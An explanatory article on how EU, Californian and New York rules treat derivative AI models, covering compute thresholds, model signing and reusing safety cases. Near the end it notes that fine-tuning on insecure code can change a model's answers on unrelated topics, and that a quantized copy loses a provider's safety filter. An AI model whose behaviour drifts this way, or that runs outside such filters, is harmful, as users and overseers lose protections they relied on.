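The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but it has practical reasons for using it. A company can estimate its computing power before it starts training, without running safety tests or arguing about which ones to use. The threshold is also relative to the original model, so it treats small and large models alike. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*, a Commission spokesperson points out that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and argues that small modifications should not bring undue burdens.

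These are good reasons for a simple rule about who must write documentation, especially since several of the duties concern training data, and more compute usually means more data. They are much weaker reasons for using that rule to decide which derivatives need a safety test. The guidelines leave some room for other evidence, because they treat the threshold as only an indication of a significant change and call for each case to be assessed individually. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible and describes the one-third limit as the specific point at which modifiers become providers. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

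### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the reported changes do not affect the reference-model rule or the one-third threshold. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reported that the amendments postponed rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. They also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

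The Code also appears to have kept its structure. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), which interprets another part of the Safety and Security chapter, uses the same numbering as the July 2025 version.

Enforcement of the rules has changed more than their text. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order a model's withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Companies that rely on a reference model may now have to defend the comparison to a regulator that can fine them.

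### Derivatives under two American laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. But the law's duties fall on developers who have used, or plan to use, that much computing power themselves. A small company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model would therefore normally have no duties.

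A covered developer has to publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of an existing frontier model. The law sets no numerical limit for what counts as substantial, but the largest developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. This is more flexible than a compute threshold, since a developer could base its decision on changes in the model's behaviour, but it also lets each developer choose its own standard.

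SB 53 has no special rule for distillation, so a student model is covered only if it meets the general definition. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and any model distilled from one of them if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A student could therefore be covered because of its teacher, which the EU's method of counting compute does not allow.

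Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The June definition shows how a law can take teacher models into account, but the final New York rule may differ.

### Signing a derivative separately

Software security has a precedent for keeping a parent's approval separate from its child's. A developer can compute a checksum of a model's files and sign it with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the files and whether they have changed since. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, has a subproject called model-transparency for signing machine-learning models.

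A proposal for model-transparency would make a derivative's signature independent of its parent's. In the example family, the company that made F would sign F, and whoever made Q, the 4-bit copy, would sign Q. The company's signature on F could not cover Q anyway, because rounding the parameters changes the files and the signature check would fail.

Q's maker could still include the checksum of F's files in Q's signed record, to identify exactly which version of F the maker claimed to have used. This would not prove the claim, and neither signature would show that a model was safe. A testing laboratory could add a signed statement of its results for F, but the statement would apply only to files with that checksum, so Q would need its own.

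### Reusing part of a safety case

Engineers in older industries face the same problem when they modify an aircraft or a railway signal. They often write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Kelly and McDermid, 1999) describes how to update a safety case after a change. Engineers first identify which claims, assumptions and pieces of evidence the change puts in doubt. They then trace the effects through the rest of the argument and revise only the parts that no longer hold.

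The table applies this method to F, supposing that F's safety case for cyberattacks rests on three claims.

| Claim about F | Q, a 4-bit copy that runs on a laptop | A fine-tune of F on hacking exercises |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot write working attack code | Probably still holds | Needs a new test |
| It refuses most requests for attacks | Needs a short test | Needs a new test |
| A filter on the company's service blocks the rest | No longer applies | Depends on who runs the model |

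This approach can reuse some evidence without giving Q all of F's rating. It also shows which evidence is missing, since Q loses the filter's protection even if rounding doesn't change its answers.

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar process for advanced AI models, in which developers update a safety case as a model and its surroundings change, and automate some of the checks. The method depends on people recognising which claims a change could affect. This is harder for a language model than for an aircraft part with a known function, because training a model on insecure code can change its answers to questions unrelated to programming. A cautious developer would therefore retest claims about a fine-tuned model's behaviour even when the new training data seems unrelated to them.
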